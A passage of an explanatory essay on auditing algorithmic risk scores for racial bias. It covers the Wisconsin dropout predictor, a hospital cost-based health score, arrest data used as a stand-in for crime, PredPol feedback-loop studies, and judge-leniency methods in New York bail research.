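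The Markup reported in 2023 that the system raised far more false alarms about Black and Hispanic students. The state's own analysis had found a false alarm rate 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students. This result and the seemingly opposite one from Perdomo and colleagues can both be true if the false alarm rate is the false positive rate, the share of on-time graduates who had a red label.

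| | White | Non-white |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Marked red | 50 | 400 |
| Marked red but graduated on time | 40 | 240 |
| All who graduated on time | 940 | 780 |
| Share of red labels that were wrong | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 4% | 31% |

A red label here is twice as likely to be correct for a non-white student as for a white student. Yet among students who will graduate, non-white students are about seven times as likely as white students to get one. These false alarms are more common because the system gives red labels to non-white students much more often.

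Fixing one problem could make the other worse. If schools had a fixed number of places in a tutoring program, correcting the scores would move some places from white to non-white students, and more non-white students who were going to graduate would get a red label. That change is probably good overall if the label brings useful help, but bad if it mainly lowers teachers' expectations.

To find out whether the label helped students, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, comparing students just on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. These students are nearly identical, so a jump in graduation at the line should be due to the label and whatever the school did about it. The researchers estimated that a high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval -2 to 12). The estimate for a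 moderate-risk label rather than a low-risk one was 2 points (-3 to 7).

A gain of 5 points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But only 1,888 students were close enough to the high-risk line to be included in the estimate, and the data are also compatible with no effect. The estimate does make it unlikely that most of the false alarms were students who graduated because of the warning. Even a gain of 12 points would explain only a small part of the roughly 70 percent of high-risk students who graduated.

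Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the state's data about 160,000 students, and another only on facts about their schools and districts, such as size, average test results and local income. They tested both on another 40,000 students and looked at the 11 percent each model rated most at risk. In the full model's group, 61 percent graduated on time, compared with 68 percent in the school-level model's group. Neither group was close to certain to graduate, so help that added 5 percentage points to each student's chances would produce the same number of extra graduates in both.

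The school-level model works because Wisconsin is so segregated. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10 percent of its dropouts, and over two-thirds of the students at those five schools are Black or Hispanic. Targeting schools also allows help that can't be given to one student at a time, such as smaller classes.

The argument depends on help working equally well for both groups, which nobody has shown. The full model also identified roughly 300 more students in the test group who would not graduate on time. A school-level model overlooks struggling students in successful schools. By the full model's estimate, about 10 percent of the test group had less than a 90 percent chance of graduating but would not get help under the school-level ranking. Perdomo and colleagues reply that those schools have fewer such students and more staff time for each. They also caution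 against applying the result to places with a different geography, such as New York City.

### Predicting success in college

Colleges use similar models to decide whom to admit and whom to support. In *Inside the Black Box* (2024), Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues built several models to predict whether students would earn a bachelor's degree. They used the kinds of information colleges commonly have, taken from a national survey that followed about 15,000 American high school students.

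| | Earned a degree, but the model predicted failure | Earned no degree, but the model predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Black students | 19% | 33% |
| Hispanic students | 21% | 28% |
| White students | 12% | 65% |
| Asian students | 6% | 73% |

Such a model could disadvantage different groups depending on how a college used it. An admissions office that relied on it would turn away capable Black and Hispanic students more often than capable white and Asian ones. If the college used it to offer tutoring, the second column would matter more, and the students who missed out on help they needed would mostly be white and Asian.

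Gándara and colleagues also tried common techniques for reducing bias in a model, but these generally failed to eliminate the gaps between groups in either the predictions or their accuracy.

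## Checking what a score was built to predict

The audits of COMPAS, PATTERN and Wisconsin's dropout score compared each score with the kind of outcome it was built to predict, so they couldn't reveal a problem with the outcome itself. If arrests or medical bills misrepresent one group more than another, a model can predict them accurately and still mislead the people who use it, a problem called label bias. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, points out that more data doesn't help, because the model only gets better at predicting the flawed outcome. Fairness tests that rely on the same outcome can be misleading too.

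A label audit needs a second measure that is closer to what the institution wants to know. The auditor takes people with the same score and compares the groups on that measure. If the groups differ, the same score means something different for each group.

### A health score that predicted spending

The best-known label audit is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). It examined a commercial score that hospitals used to choose patients for care management programs, which give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type covered about 200 million people in the United States each year.

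At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the program. Above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked the patient's doctor to consider it. The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included diagnoses, drugs and costs, but not race. The score was built to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

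The researchers had the scores and medical records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients. The score was good at predicting spending, which was its label, so an auditor who looked only at spending would have cleared the tool. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to have average costs of $35,541 and white patients $34,059.

But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Diagnoses depend partly on how often someone sees a doctor, so test results are a useful check. These also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anemia.

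The score was calibrated for spending but not for illness because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific illnesses. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage doesn't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including difficulties with transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

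To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it. This raised the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. But the simulation used illnesses recorded during the year the score was meant to predict, which no hospital could know in advance. For a more realistic test, they trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label, and looked at the 3 percent of patients each model ranked highest.

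| Label | Black share of top 3% | Top group's share of all spending | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total spending to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. Predicting spending made some sense, since the programs are partly meant to save money. But they save it by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care, so even a hospital that cared only about money might do better with avoidable spending as the label. None of the three labels measures how much the programs would help a patient. Hospitals assume that the sickest patients would benefit most.

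Doctors corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking patients at random at each score level would have produced 18.3 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Picking those with the worst predicted health at each level would have produced 26.9 percent.

### What the maker did next

The researchers took their results to Optum, the UnitedHealth company that made the score. Optum repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together they tested a version that predicted a combination of health and spending, which reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. The test doesn't show that any hospital's patients were treated differently as a result.

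Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading", Ledford reported in the *Nature* article *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019). The company said hospitals were meant to consider several things besides the cost model, above all the doctor's expertise. The enrollment figures suggest that this safeguard did little at the hospital in the study. New York's financial regulator told UnitedHealth to show that the tool was not biased or stop using it, according to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*.

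A year later, the news site STAT found the same problem with multiple algorithms in hospitals across the country, according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Study* (2020). STAT reported that at least half a dozen other widely used products predicted costs in a similar way. No later count seems to be public, so it is unclear how many hospitals still choose patients by predicted spending.

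### Rearrest as a measure of crime

A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but risk tools usually predict whether the defendant will be arrested again. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that researchers studying these tools often give too little attention to how the recorded outcomes come about.

The gap between arrests and offending is best documented for drug and traffic offences, for which police choose where to look instead of waiting for a victim to call. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) describes two studies in which researchers measured offending separately from arrests or tickets. In Seattle, researchers used surveys and field observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. They found that police arrested Black people who delivered drugs at a higher rate than white people who did, because police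 concentrated on certain areas. In the other study, researchers measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that police issued tickets at different rates in different neighborhoods, even after adjusting for how much people sped.

Many researchers consider arrests for violence a fairer measure, because police have less discretion over them. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested this on about 3.5 million violent incidents reported to police in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, and the records gave the offender's race whether or not police made an arrest.

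| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

For robbery and assault, the racial gap in arrests is the reverse of the one for drugs, and most of it comes from where the crimes took place. In Memphis, where 89 percent of the offenders in simple assaults were Black, police made an arrest in 26 percent of cases. In the Nashville area, where 57 percent were Black, they made an arrest in 54 percent. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the lower rates in places with more Black offenders: police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, and residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them.

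The PATTERN audit found that Black men were more likely to have a new arrest for violence than white men with the same violence score. If police elsewhere are also less likely to make an arrest when an assault is committed by a Black offender, the gap in actual violence would be larger than the audit shows. Low arrest rates for rape also mean that a tool trained on arrests will badly underestimate the risk from sex offenders of any race.

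Police reports are an imperfect second measure because they leave out unreported crimes. Victims can also be mistaken about the offender, and the data mostly count Hispanic people as white.

### How an extra input can make a score worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that giving a model all the available information can fail when the label is biased. Developers often do this because they expect the model to give no weight to whatever doesn't help. In an invented example, two neighborhoods each have 200 residents, of whom 100 commit one offence every year and the rest commit none. Police catch half of the offenders in one neighborhood and a fifth in the other.

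| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested in year 1 | 50 | 20 |
| Not arrested in year 1 | 150 | 180 |
| Of those not arrested, offend in year 2 | 50 (33%) | 80 (44%) |
| Of those not arrested, arrested in year 2 | 25 (17%) | 16 (9%) |

Among people with no arrest in year 1, those in the heavily policed neighborhood are less likely to offend, because police there have already caught more of the offenders. They are still more likely to be arrested in year 2. A model that uses neighborhood as an input will therefore predict arrests better, but it will give a higher score to the group that is less likely to offend. Without that input, it would give both groups the same score.

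Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the label, Z the extra input and X the other inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving out Z generally gives better predictions of Y if, among people with the same X, Z is correlated positively with Y′ and negatively with Y, or the reverse. The proof assumes that the model's prediction is linear in Z. If the label differs from the true outcome only by random noise, extra inputs generally improve predictions of Y.

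A developer can calculate an input's correlation with the label from the data, but usually has to assume its correlation with the true outcome. The researchers tried a range of assumptions on records of 25,918 felony arrests in one US county. Leaving out the area of arrest gave better predictions of crime when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than people of the same age and criminal record arrested elsewhere. Including it gave better predictions when they assumed that those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

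Healthcare allows a firmer test because researchers have a measure of illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict spending, using a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. One model used 150 inputs, and the other used the 128 that remained after removing past spending and demographic data. At every program size they tried, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the next year.

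### School discipline records

A school that wanted to predict misbehavior would probably have to use suspensions or referrals to the principal's office as the label. Wisconsin's dropout prediction system already used suspensions as an input. Researchers have checked whether a suspension reflects the same behavior in each group by comparing students involved in the same incident.

Shi and Zhu (2022), in *Equal time for equal crime?*, did this with one state's records and found that Black students' suspensions were about a twentieth of a day longer than white students'. A similar study, described in Brookings' *Disciplinary referrals, teachers, and the sources of racial disciplinary disproportionalities*, found that Black students were about 2 percentage points more likely to be suspended than white students in the same incident, a large difference relative to the white students' rate of 2.6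 percent. Both comparisons assume that the students behaved equally badly, which the records can't fully confirm.

They also miss any bias in who gets reported. Liu, Penner and Gao (2023), in *Troublemakers?*, studied referrals to the principal's office in a large Californian district. According to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education's *Study shows small number of teachers account for half of racial discipline*, Black students had 3.4 times as many referrals as white students, but only 1.6 times as many without the 5 percent of teachers who made the most referrals. A student's record therefore depends partly on who teaches them, although these ratios don't show whether those teachers faced worse behavior.

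### When the second measure is wrong or missing

Test scores can look like an objective check on teachers' judgment. In the Netherlands, primary school teachers recommend a secondary school track for each student at about age 12. Children from poorer families get lower recommendations than richer children with the same test scores. School inspectors reported this in 2016, and the government later gave tests a larger role.

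But tests contain random error, which can create a gap in recommendations between richer and poorer students with the same score, even if teachers are fair. Suppose richer students average 60 on a test and poorer students average 40, and one student from each group scores 50. The richer student is more likely to have had a bad day and the poorer student a good one. If 80 percent of the variation in scores within each group reflects real ability, the best estimates of their ability are 52 and 48. A teacher who knows both students well might correctly rate the richer one higher. Van Huizen, Jacobs and Oosterveen (2024), in *Teacher bias or measurement error?*, used earlier tests to estimate this error for 148,019 Dutch students. In the 2025 version of their paper, measurement error explains 35 to 43 percent of the gap in recommendations. The rest may reflect bias, or things like motivation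 that teachers are supposed to consider.

Random error has less effect on the main comparison by Obermeyer and colleagues, because they compared patients with the same score and knew each score exactly. Random mistakes in counting illnesses would mostly average out. Missed diagnoses would not average out, but doctors were probably more likely to miss illnesses in Black patients, who had fewer outpatient visits. If so, the true gap in health was larger than the study found.

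Often there is no better measure, so Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample, or testing a range of assumptions if that is impossible. Sometimes the institution hasn't settled what it wants to measure. *Lost in Translation* (2022), a study of machine learning in education, warns that a university that predicts only "strength of candidate" has already pushed aside goals such as wider access.

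*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) introduces AEquity, a method meant to make label audits easier by comparing how well a model can learn each possible label for each group. Its developers tested it on total spending, avoidable spending and chronic conditions, and concluded that it could identify the least biased label using records of only 1,024 patients. A hospital would still need to have a better label among its options.

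Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, asks whether a score predicts something it shouldn't, such as race, better than it predicts any reasonable measure of success. She trained a model on law students' admission test scores and college grades to predict whether their first-year law school grades would be above the median. When one student with an outcome was compared with one without it, the first had the higher score 63 percent of the time for above-median first-year grades, 76 percent for passing the bar exam and 89 percent for being white. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

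Coston's formal test adjusts the score to fit each outcome and then compares the errors for each student. Race was the best-predicted outcome for 91 percent of students, but 93 percent of the students were white, so a useless score would produce a similar result. After adjustment, a useless score would give every student a 93 percent chance of being white, which is nearly right for most of them. It would also give every student a 50 percent chance of above-median grades, which is far off for all of them. The 89 percent figure is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how many students are white. Even so, grades are harder to predict than race because they also depend on what happens after admission. Coston treats a failed test as inconclusive and recommends collecting more data, then reconsidering what the school is trying to predict.

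## Simulations of predictive policing and a field test

Predictive policing uses past records to forecast crime. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* divides it into place-based tools, which forecast where crime will happen, and person-based tools, which forecast who will be involved. Like court scores that predict rearrest, these tools use police records, which are an incomplete measure of crime. The forecasts can also change those records. If police send officers to a neighborhood because of a forecast and they find crime there, the records of that crime become data for the next forecast.

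PredPol, an early and widely used place-based tool, marks boxes 500 feet square on a map for officers to patrol during a shift. It uses the type, place and time of past crimes and no information about race. Its method comes from models of earthquake aftershocks. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the forecast crime rate for an area at time t as:

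rate = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the area's background rate, and the sum runs over the earlier crimes recorded there, at times tᵢ. Each one raises the forecast for a while. The parameter θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω is the rate at which the effect fades.

### Two districts with the same crime

Suppose North and South have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 60 crimes in North and 40 in South because they used to patrol North more. They now send out 100 patrols a month. Each patrol has a 10 percent chance of discovering a crime wherever it goes, and the software learns only from these discoveries.

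| | Records in North | Records in South | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After a year, if patrols follow each district's share of records | 132 | 88 | 60% |
| After a year, if every patrol goes to the district with more records | 180 | 40 | 82% |

If police divide patrols in proportion to past records, North gets 60 percent of the patrols and therefore 60 percent of the new records. The original error stays the same size, and each month's data seem to confirm it. If police instead send every patrol to the district with the most records, the error grows. PredPol is closer to this second rule, because it marks only the areas with the highest forecasts.

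Reports from residents help. If residents of each district also report 10 crimes a month, regardless of where the patrols go, North's share drifts back towards 50 percent under the first rule and settles at two-thirds under the second.

### The Oakland simulation

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested the feedback argument on Oakland, California. They needed a measure of crime that didn't come from the police, so they used a national health survey and a synthetic population matching the city's demographics to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighborhoods as elsewhere.

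Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police drug records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. This result shows only that skewed records produce a skewed forecast. To simulate feedback, they added 20 percent to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent police, and its forecasts became increasingly concentrated on those places. Because the 20 percent is an assumption, the simulation shows what would follow if police recorded more crime where they patrolled more, but not how much more they actually record.

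Critics objected that people don't always use drugs at home and that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, Lum replies that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents were for possession, which she thinks is more likely than dealing to happen near home. She chose drugs because an independent survey existed, and she argues that any unrepresentative crime record would cause the same problem. Her argument is right in principle, but it doesn't show how skewed the records of burglary or car theft are, since victims report most of those crimes.

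### When feedback runs away

Ensign and colleagues worked out mathematically when the feedback loop gets out of control. In their model, an urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, colored by district. Each day an officer draws a ball, visits the matching district, puts the ball back, and adds another of the same color if they discover a crime. The researchers generously assume that officers discover crime at its true rate.

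If the two districts have equal crime, the software does not learn this. North's long-run share of balls is random, and its likely range depends on the starting records. If North starts with 60 balls and the other district with 40, North's share will usually end up between 50 and 70 percent. If they start with 3 and 2, it could end up almost anywhere.

If crime rates differ at all, one district eventually gets every patrol. Suppose a visit finds crime 10 percent of the time in North and 11 percent of the time in South, and each district starts with half the patrols. South then produces 52 percent of the new records, which raises its share of patrols and, in turn, its share of the next records. The same thing happens even if North starts with more records, so in the very long run patrols concentrate where they find more crime, regardless of which district police originally preferred.

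The drift toward South can be very slow. If North and South start with 50 records each, South's share reaches 60 percent only after North's records have grown almost 60-fold. It is faster if the rates are further apart or if old records drop out of the data, as they do in PredPol.

Ensign and colleagues also let the model learn from crimes that residents report. They used two Oakland areas where estimated drug use would justify splitting patrols 57 to 43 percent. When the model learned only from crimes that police discovered, the first area ended up with all the patrols. When reported crimes had half the weight, their formula gives that area about 60 percent, close to the justified 57. But this assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate, whether or not police are around. In simulations of PredPol, the forecasts varied wildly from run to run, and adding reported crimes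 didn't fully solve the problem.

The proposed remedy is to discard some of the crimes that patrols discover. If 90 percent of patrols go to North, 90 percent of the crimes they discover there are discarded, as are 10 percent of those they discover in South. Suppose the two districts have equal crime, and 90 patrols in North find nine crimes while 10 in South find one. On average, 0.9 of a crime would remain from each district. A police force could do this without changing the software, though it would have to record which crimes its patrols discovered. The remedy doesn't correct for differences in how readily residents call the police.

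Feedback in predictive policing does not necessarily disadvantage Black neighborhoods. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore using records of all crimes. Bias grew faster under PredPol than under simpler hot-spot maps, but PredPol was still fairer and more accurate on average. Patrols mostly shifted towards white neighborhoods, especially downtown.

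### The Los Angeles experiment

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested the method on real patrols. The Los Angeles trial ran in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 marked boxes and patrolled them when they had time. The map was assigned at random from two versions, one drawn by an algorithm and one by a police analyst, and officers didn't know that there were two kinds. The algorithm learned from reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which depend much less on where police patrol than reports of drug offences do.

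*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) later compared the arrests. PredPol's founders conducted the study, so they had an interest in the result. The table adds up the study's figures for the three divisions.

| | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| All arrests | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black share | 41% | 41% |
| Latino share | 45% | 46% |
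| White share | 14% | 13% |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Black share | 49% | 56% |
| Latino share | 40% | 34% |
| White share | 12% | 10% |

None of the differences in ethnic shares was statistically significant. Arrests inside the algorithm's boxes nearly doubled, but those boxes also had about twice as much reported crime, so arrests per crime didn't rise. This is good evidence against a large, immediate change in who gets arrested when an algorithm replaces an analyst.

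It is weaker evidence against smaller changes. Only 3 percent of arrests on the analyst's days and 6 percent on the algorithm's days were inside the boxes, so the comparison of all arrests mostly measures policing that the maps didn't direct. In Southwest Division, the Black share of arrests inside the boxes was 70 percent with the analyst's maps and 76 percent with the algorithm's. With so few arrests, that gap could easily be chance, but the data are also compatible with a gap more than twice as large.

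The experiment also couldn't detect any bias the two methods shared, because it compared two ways of policing the same areas. If analysts already sent too many patrols to Black neighborhoods and the algorithm did the same, the experiment would find no difference. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the arrests were biased in the first place. They also had no data on stops and searches, and only 1.6 percent of the department's contacts with the public are arrests.

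The field test also could not test for a feedback loop. The two kinds of map alternated at random within each division, and crimes recorded on any day went into the police files that both methods later used, so any feedback would have affected both. A better test would assign whole districts to one method for several years and keep their records separate.

The evidence that the algorithm reduced crime is modest too. With an average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4 percent using the algorithm's maps and 3.5 percent using the analysts' maps. Brantingham and colleagues say these estimates are too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions site wrongly presents the 7.4 percent as the algorithm's advantage over the analysts.

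### What PredPol told police to do

According to The Markup (2021), a separate study led by one of PredPol's founders found that the tool would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The researchers found a way to shrink the gap, but it made the tool somewhat less accurate. The company didn't adopt it, saying that it would reduce protection for the neighborhoods with the most victims. Whether the gap is unfair depends partly on whether residents experience a patrol as protection, surveillance or both.

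The Markup audited 5.9 million predictions for 38 US cities and counties from 2018 to 2021 that PredPol had left on an unsecured server. Reporters matched the predictions to census areas of roughly 600 to 3,000 people and compared the 5 percent of areas with the most predictions to the whole jurisdiction. These areas had a larger share of Black or Latino residents in 32 of the 38 places, and a larger share of low-income households in 27. Across all areas, race and the number of predictions were fairly weakly linked, with median correlations of 0.16 for the Black share of residents and −0.26 for the white share.

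PredPol's chief executive replied that residents of the targeted areas reported more crime. The audit can't rule this out, because it compared predictions with population rather than with an independent measure of crime. It found that some police forces used the tool for drug offences, against the company's advice, so the Oakland simulation was less hypothetical than critics had suggested. Piscataway, New Jersey, received nearly 9,600 drug predictions.

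Officers may also have ignored the maps, in which case the forecasts could not have created a feedback loop. Police in Plainfield, New Jersey, recorded visits in response to fewer than 2 percent of predictions, although those records may be incomplete. In the 11 places with usable data, arrest rates in the targeted areas were about the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime that day.

Plainfield's visit records let reporters check the tool's accuracy. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that they had to exclude places where officers went, because a patrol might have prevented the predicted crime. Of the 23,631 remaining predictions from 2018, fewer than 100 matched a reported crime, according to *It turns out that predictive policing software is pretty terrible at predicting*, reprinted by Hackernoon (2025). Following such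 predictions is a poor use of officers' time, but the result doesn't show that the software was worse than the alternatives, since any forecast for one block and one shift will usually be wrong.

### Who uses these tools in 2026

Los Angeles dropped PredPol in April 2020 after years of criticism over racial bias. Based on The Markup's dates, 20 of the 38 places in its audit had stopped using the software by the end of that year. Plainfield hardly used it before dropping it, and the company, by then called Geolitica, was due to close at the end of 2023, according to ArnoldIT's *Predictive Analytics and Law Enforcement* (2023). There seems to be no current count of American police departments that use similar products.

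Person-based tools have drawn even more criticism. Black men received 85 percent of the highest scores on Chicago's list of people at risk of involvement in gun violence, and some of them had no record of violence. In Pasco County, Florida, sheriff's deputies made more than 12,500 checks on people the office expected to offend, at least a tenth of them minors. Such visits can also create feedback, because officers who keep returning to someone's home have more chances to record an offence.

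The US Border Patrol now does something similar with drivers. Tau and Burke (2025) reported in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* that the agency monitors millions of them in a secretive program. 404 Media reported in *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* that the agency's units also analyze financial activity and pass names to local police. In one case, reported by Techdirt in September 2026, police in Montana stopped a man after a tip about him and gave an obstructed license plate as the reason.

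Britain is expanding its use of crime forecasting. In 2025 Amnesty International found that at least 33 police forces, almost three-quarters of the UK total, had used predictive systems. In April 2026 the government began giving 27 forces maps that show where knife crime concentrates, to within 0.1 square kilometers, according to Police Professional's *Forces to be given mapping technology to tackle knife crime hotspots* (2026). A national map meant to predict crime is due by 2030. Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI* also describes a proposal to use prediction to identify the 1,000 most dangerous men.

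Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records a January debate in the House of Lords on an amendment that would make police forces disclose their algorithms under the government's transparency standard.

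## Comparing judges who see similar cases

Court records can't show how a defendant jailed before trial would have behaved if released. This problem, known as selective labels, also arises outside the courts. For example, a doctor who doesn't order a test never finds out whether the patient had the disease.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges see things the data leave out, such as a gang tattoo or signs of remorse. If judges jail people partly for those reasons, the jailed defendants may be riskier than released defendants of the same age with the same charge and record. An analyst who assumes that the two groups would have behaved the same way if released may therefore be wrong.

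Courts that assign cases almost at random offer a way around this. In New York City, judges rotate through day and night shifts at each courthouse, and shortly after their arrest, defendants appear before whichever judge is on duty. Over thousands of cases, the strict and lenient judges in a courthouse see similar defendants. The lenient judges therefore release many defendants like those the strict judges jail, and the court records what the released defendants do.

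### Estimating what nobody observed

In this example, which uses invented numbers, three judges each see 1,000 similar defendants. Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ends.

| | Released | Misconduct among those released | Number who commit misconduct | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 700 | 15% | 105 | |
| Middle judge | 800 | 18% | 144 | 39 |
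| Lenient judge | 900 | 21% | 189 | 45 |
| Everyone released (estimate) | 1,000 | 24% | 240 | 51 |

The misconduct rate rises by 3 percentage points with each extra 100 releases. If that trend stayed linear, releasing everyone would result in a misconduct rate of 24 percent. This implies that 51 of the 100 people whom even the lenient judge jailed would have committed misconduct if released.

The estimate assumes that the judges see similar defendants, and that a judge affects misconduct only by releasing people or jailing them. It also assumes that the trend continues beyond 90 percent, where there are no data. If the lenient judge jails only obviously dangerous people, perhaps 80 of the last 100 would have committed misconduct, and the true figure would be 26.9 percent. A straight line can also give a wrong estimate if lenient judges are better or worse than strict ones at telling who is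 risky.

Even without any assumption about the trend, the lenient judge's cases limit what the overall misconduct rate could be. Between none and all of the 100 jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released, so the rate must be between 18.9 and 28.9 percent. The strict judge's cases alone give a wider range, from 10.5 to 40.5 percent, so the method works best where some judges release nearly everyone.

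### Judges against an algorithm

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and three colleagues, used New York's system to compare judges with an algorithm. In the invented example, the basic comparison starts with the 900 people whom the lenient judge released, because their outcomes are known. The algorithm then selects the 100 with the highest predicted risk to be jailed, which leaves 800. If 70 of those 100 committed misconduct, then 119 of the remaining 800 did, or 15 percent, compared with 18 percent of the 800 people whom the middle judge released. This comparison requires no guess about the defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed. When the researchers did need to guess about such people, they tried a range of assumptions.

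The simulations suggested that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. It could do either while also reducing racial disparities. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that "crime" in this study mostly meant failing to appear in court, so the 24.7 percent figure is not a forecast of a similar drop in offenses such as robbery.

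The study also found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48 percent. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just the riskiest. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and treating low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious.

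A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions also did better than the judges, even though it had no information about misconduct beyond what those decisions revealed. It probably did better because it applies the judges' usual rule consistently, while the judges sometimes depart from it in particular cases.

A judge who disagrees with the algorithm isn't necessarily making a mistake. Some judges think a week in jail is a terrible thing to do to an innocent person, while others worry more about crime. Judges may also weigh a defendant's job or family. Researchers call such considerations omitted payoffs because the analysis leaves them out. New York's law limits this problem by requiring bail judges to consider only the risk of failing to appear, and the 2018 results held up when the team allowed for judges caring about employment or marriage. The problem would be much worse at sentencing,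 where judges are supposed to consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk.

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test that depends less on knowing what judges want. Suppose a judge releases a group of defendants who have often missed court, and half of them miss court again. She also jails some defendants with clean records, and other judges' cases show that at most a quarter of them would have missed court if released. If she cares about the same things in both groups, she must be misjudging the risk, because a judge should jail the riskier people first, however lenient or strict she is.

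Using the same New York data, Rambachan estimated that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes of this sort. The figure is a minimum because the test can't detect a mistake that some plausible set of preferences would excuse. He also found that letting an algorithm take over only the decisions where judges made systematic mistakes was an improvement. Letting it take over every decision could be better or worse, depending on how one weighs jailing people against misconduct. This conclusion is more cautious than the headline numbers from 2018, and it seems like the better guide to policy.

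### How much of the racial gap is discrimination

In a sample of 595,186 New York cases from 2008 to 2013, judges released 76.7 percent of white defendants and 69.5 percent of Black defendants. Some of this gap could reflect a difference in risk. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) estimates how much by comparing the release rates of white and Black defendants who would have behaved the same way if released.

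Nobody knows how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released, but the calculation requires only the share of each group that would have committed misconduct. The economists estimated this share by extending the trend across 268 judges, as in the invented example. They put it at 34.6 percent for white defendants and 43.6 percent for Black defendants. The table combines these estimates with the study's citywide averages.

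| Per 100 defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
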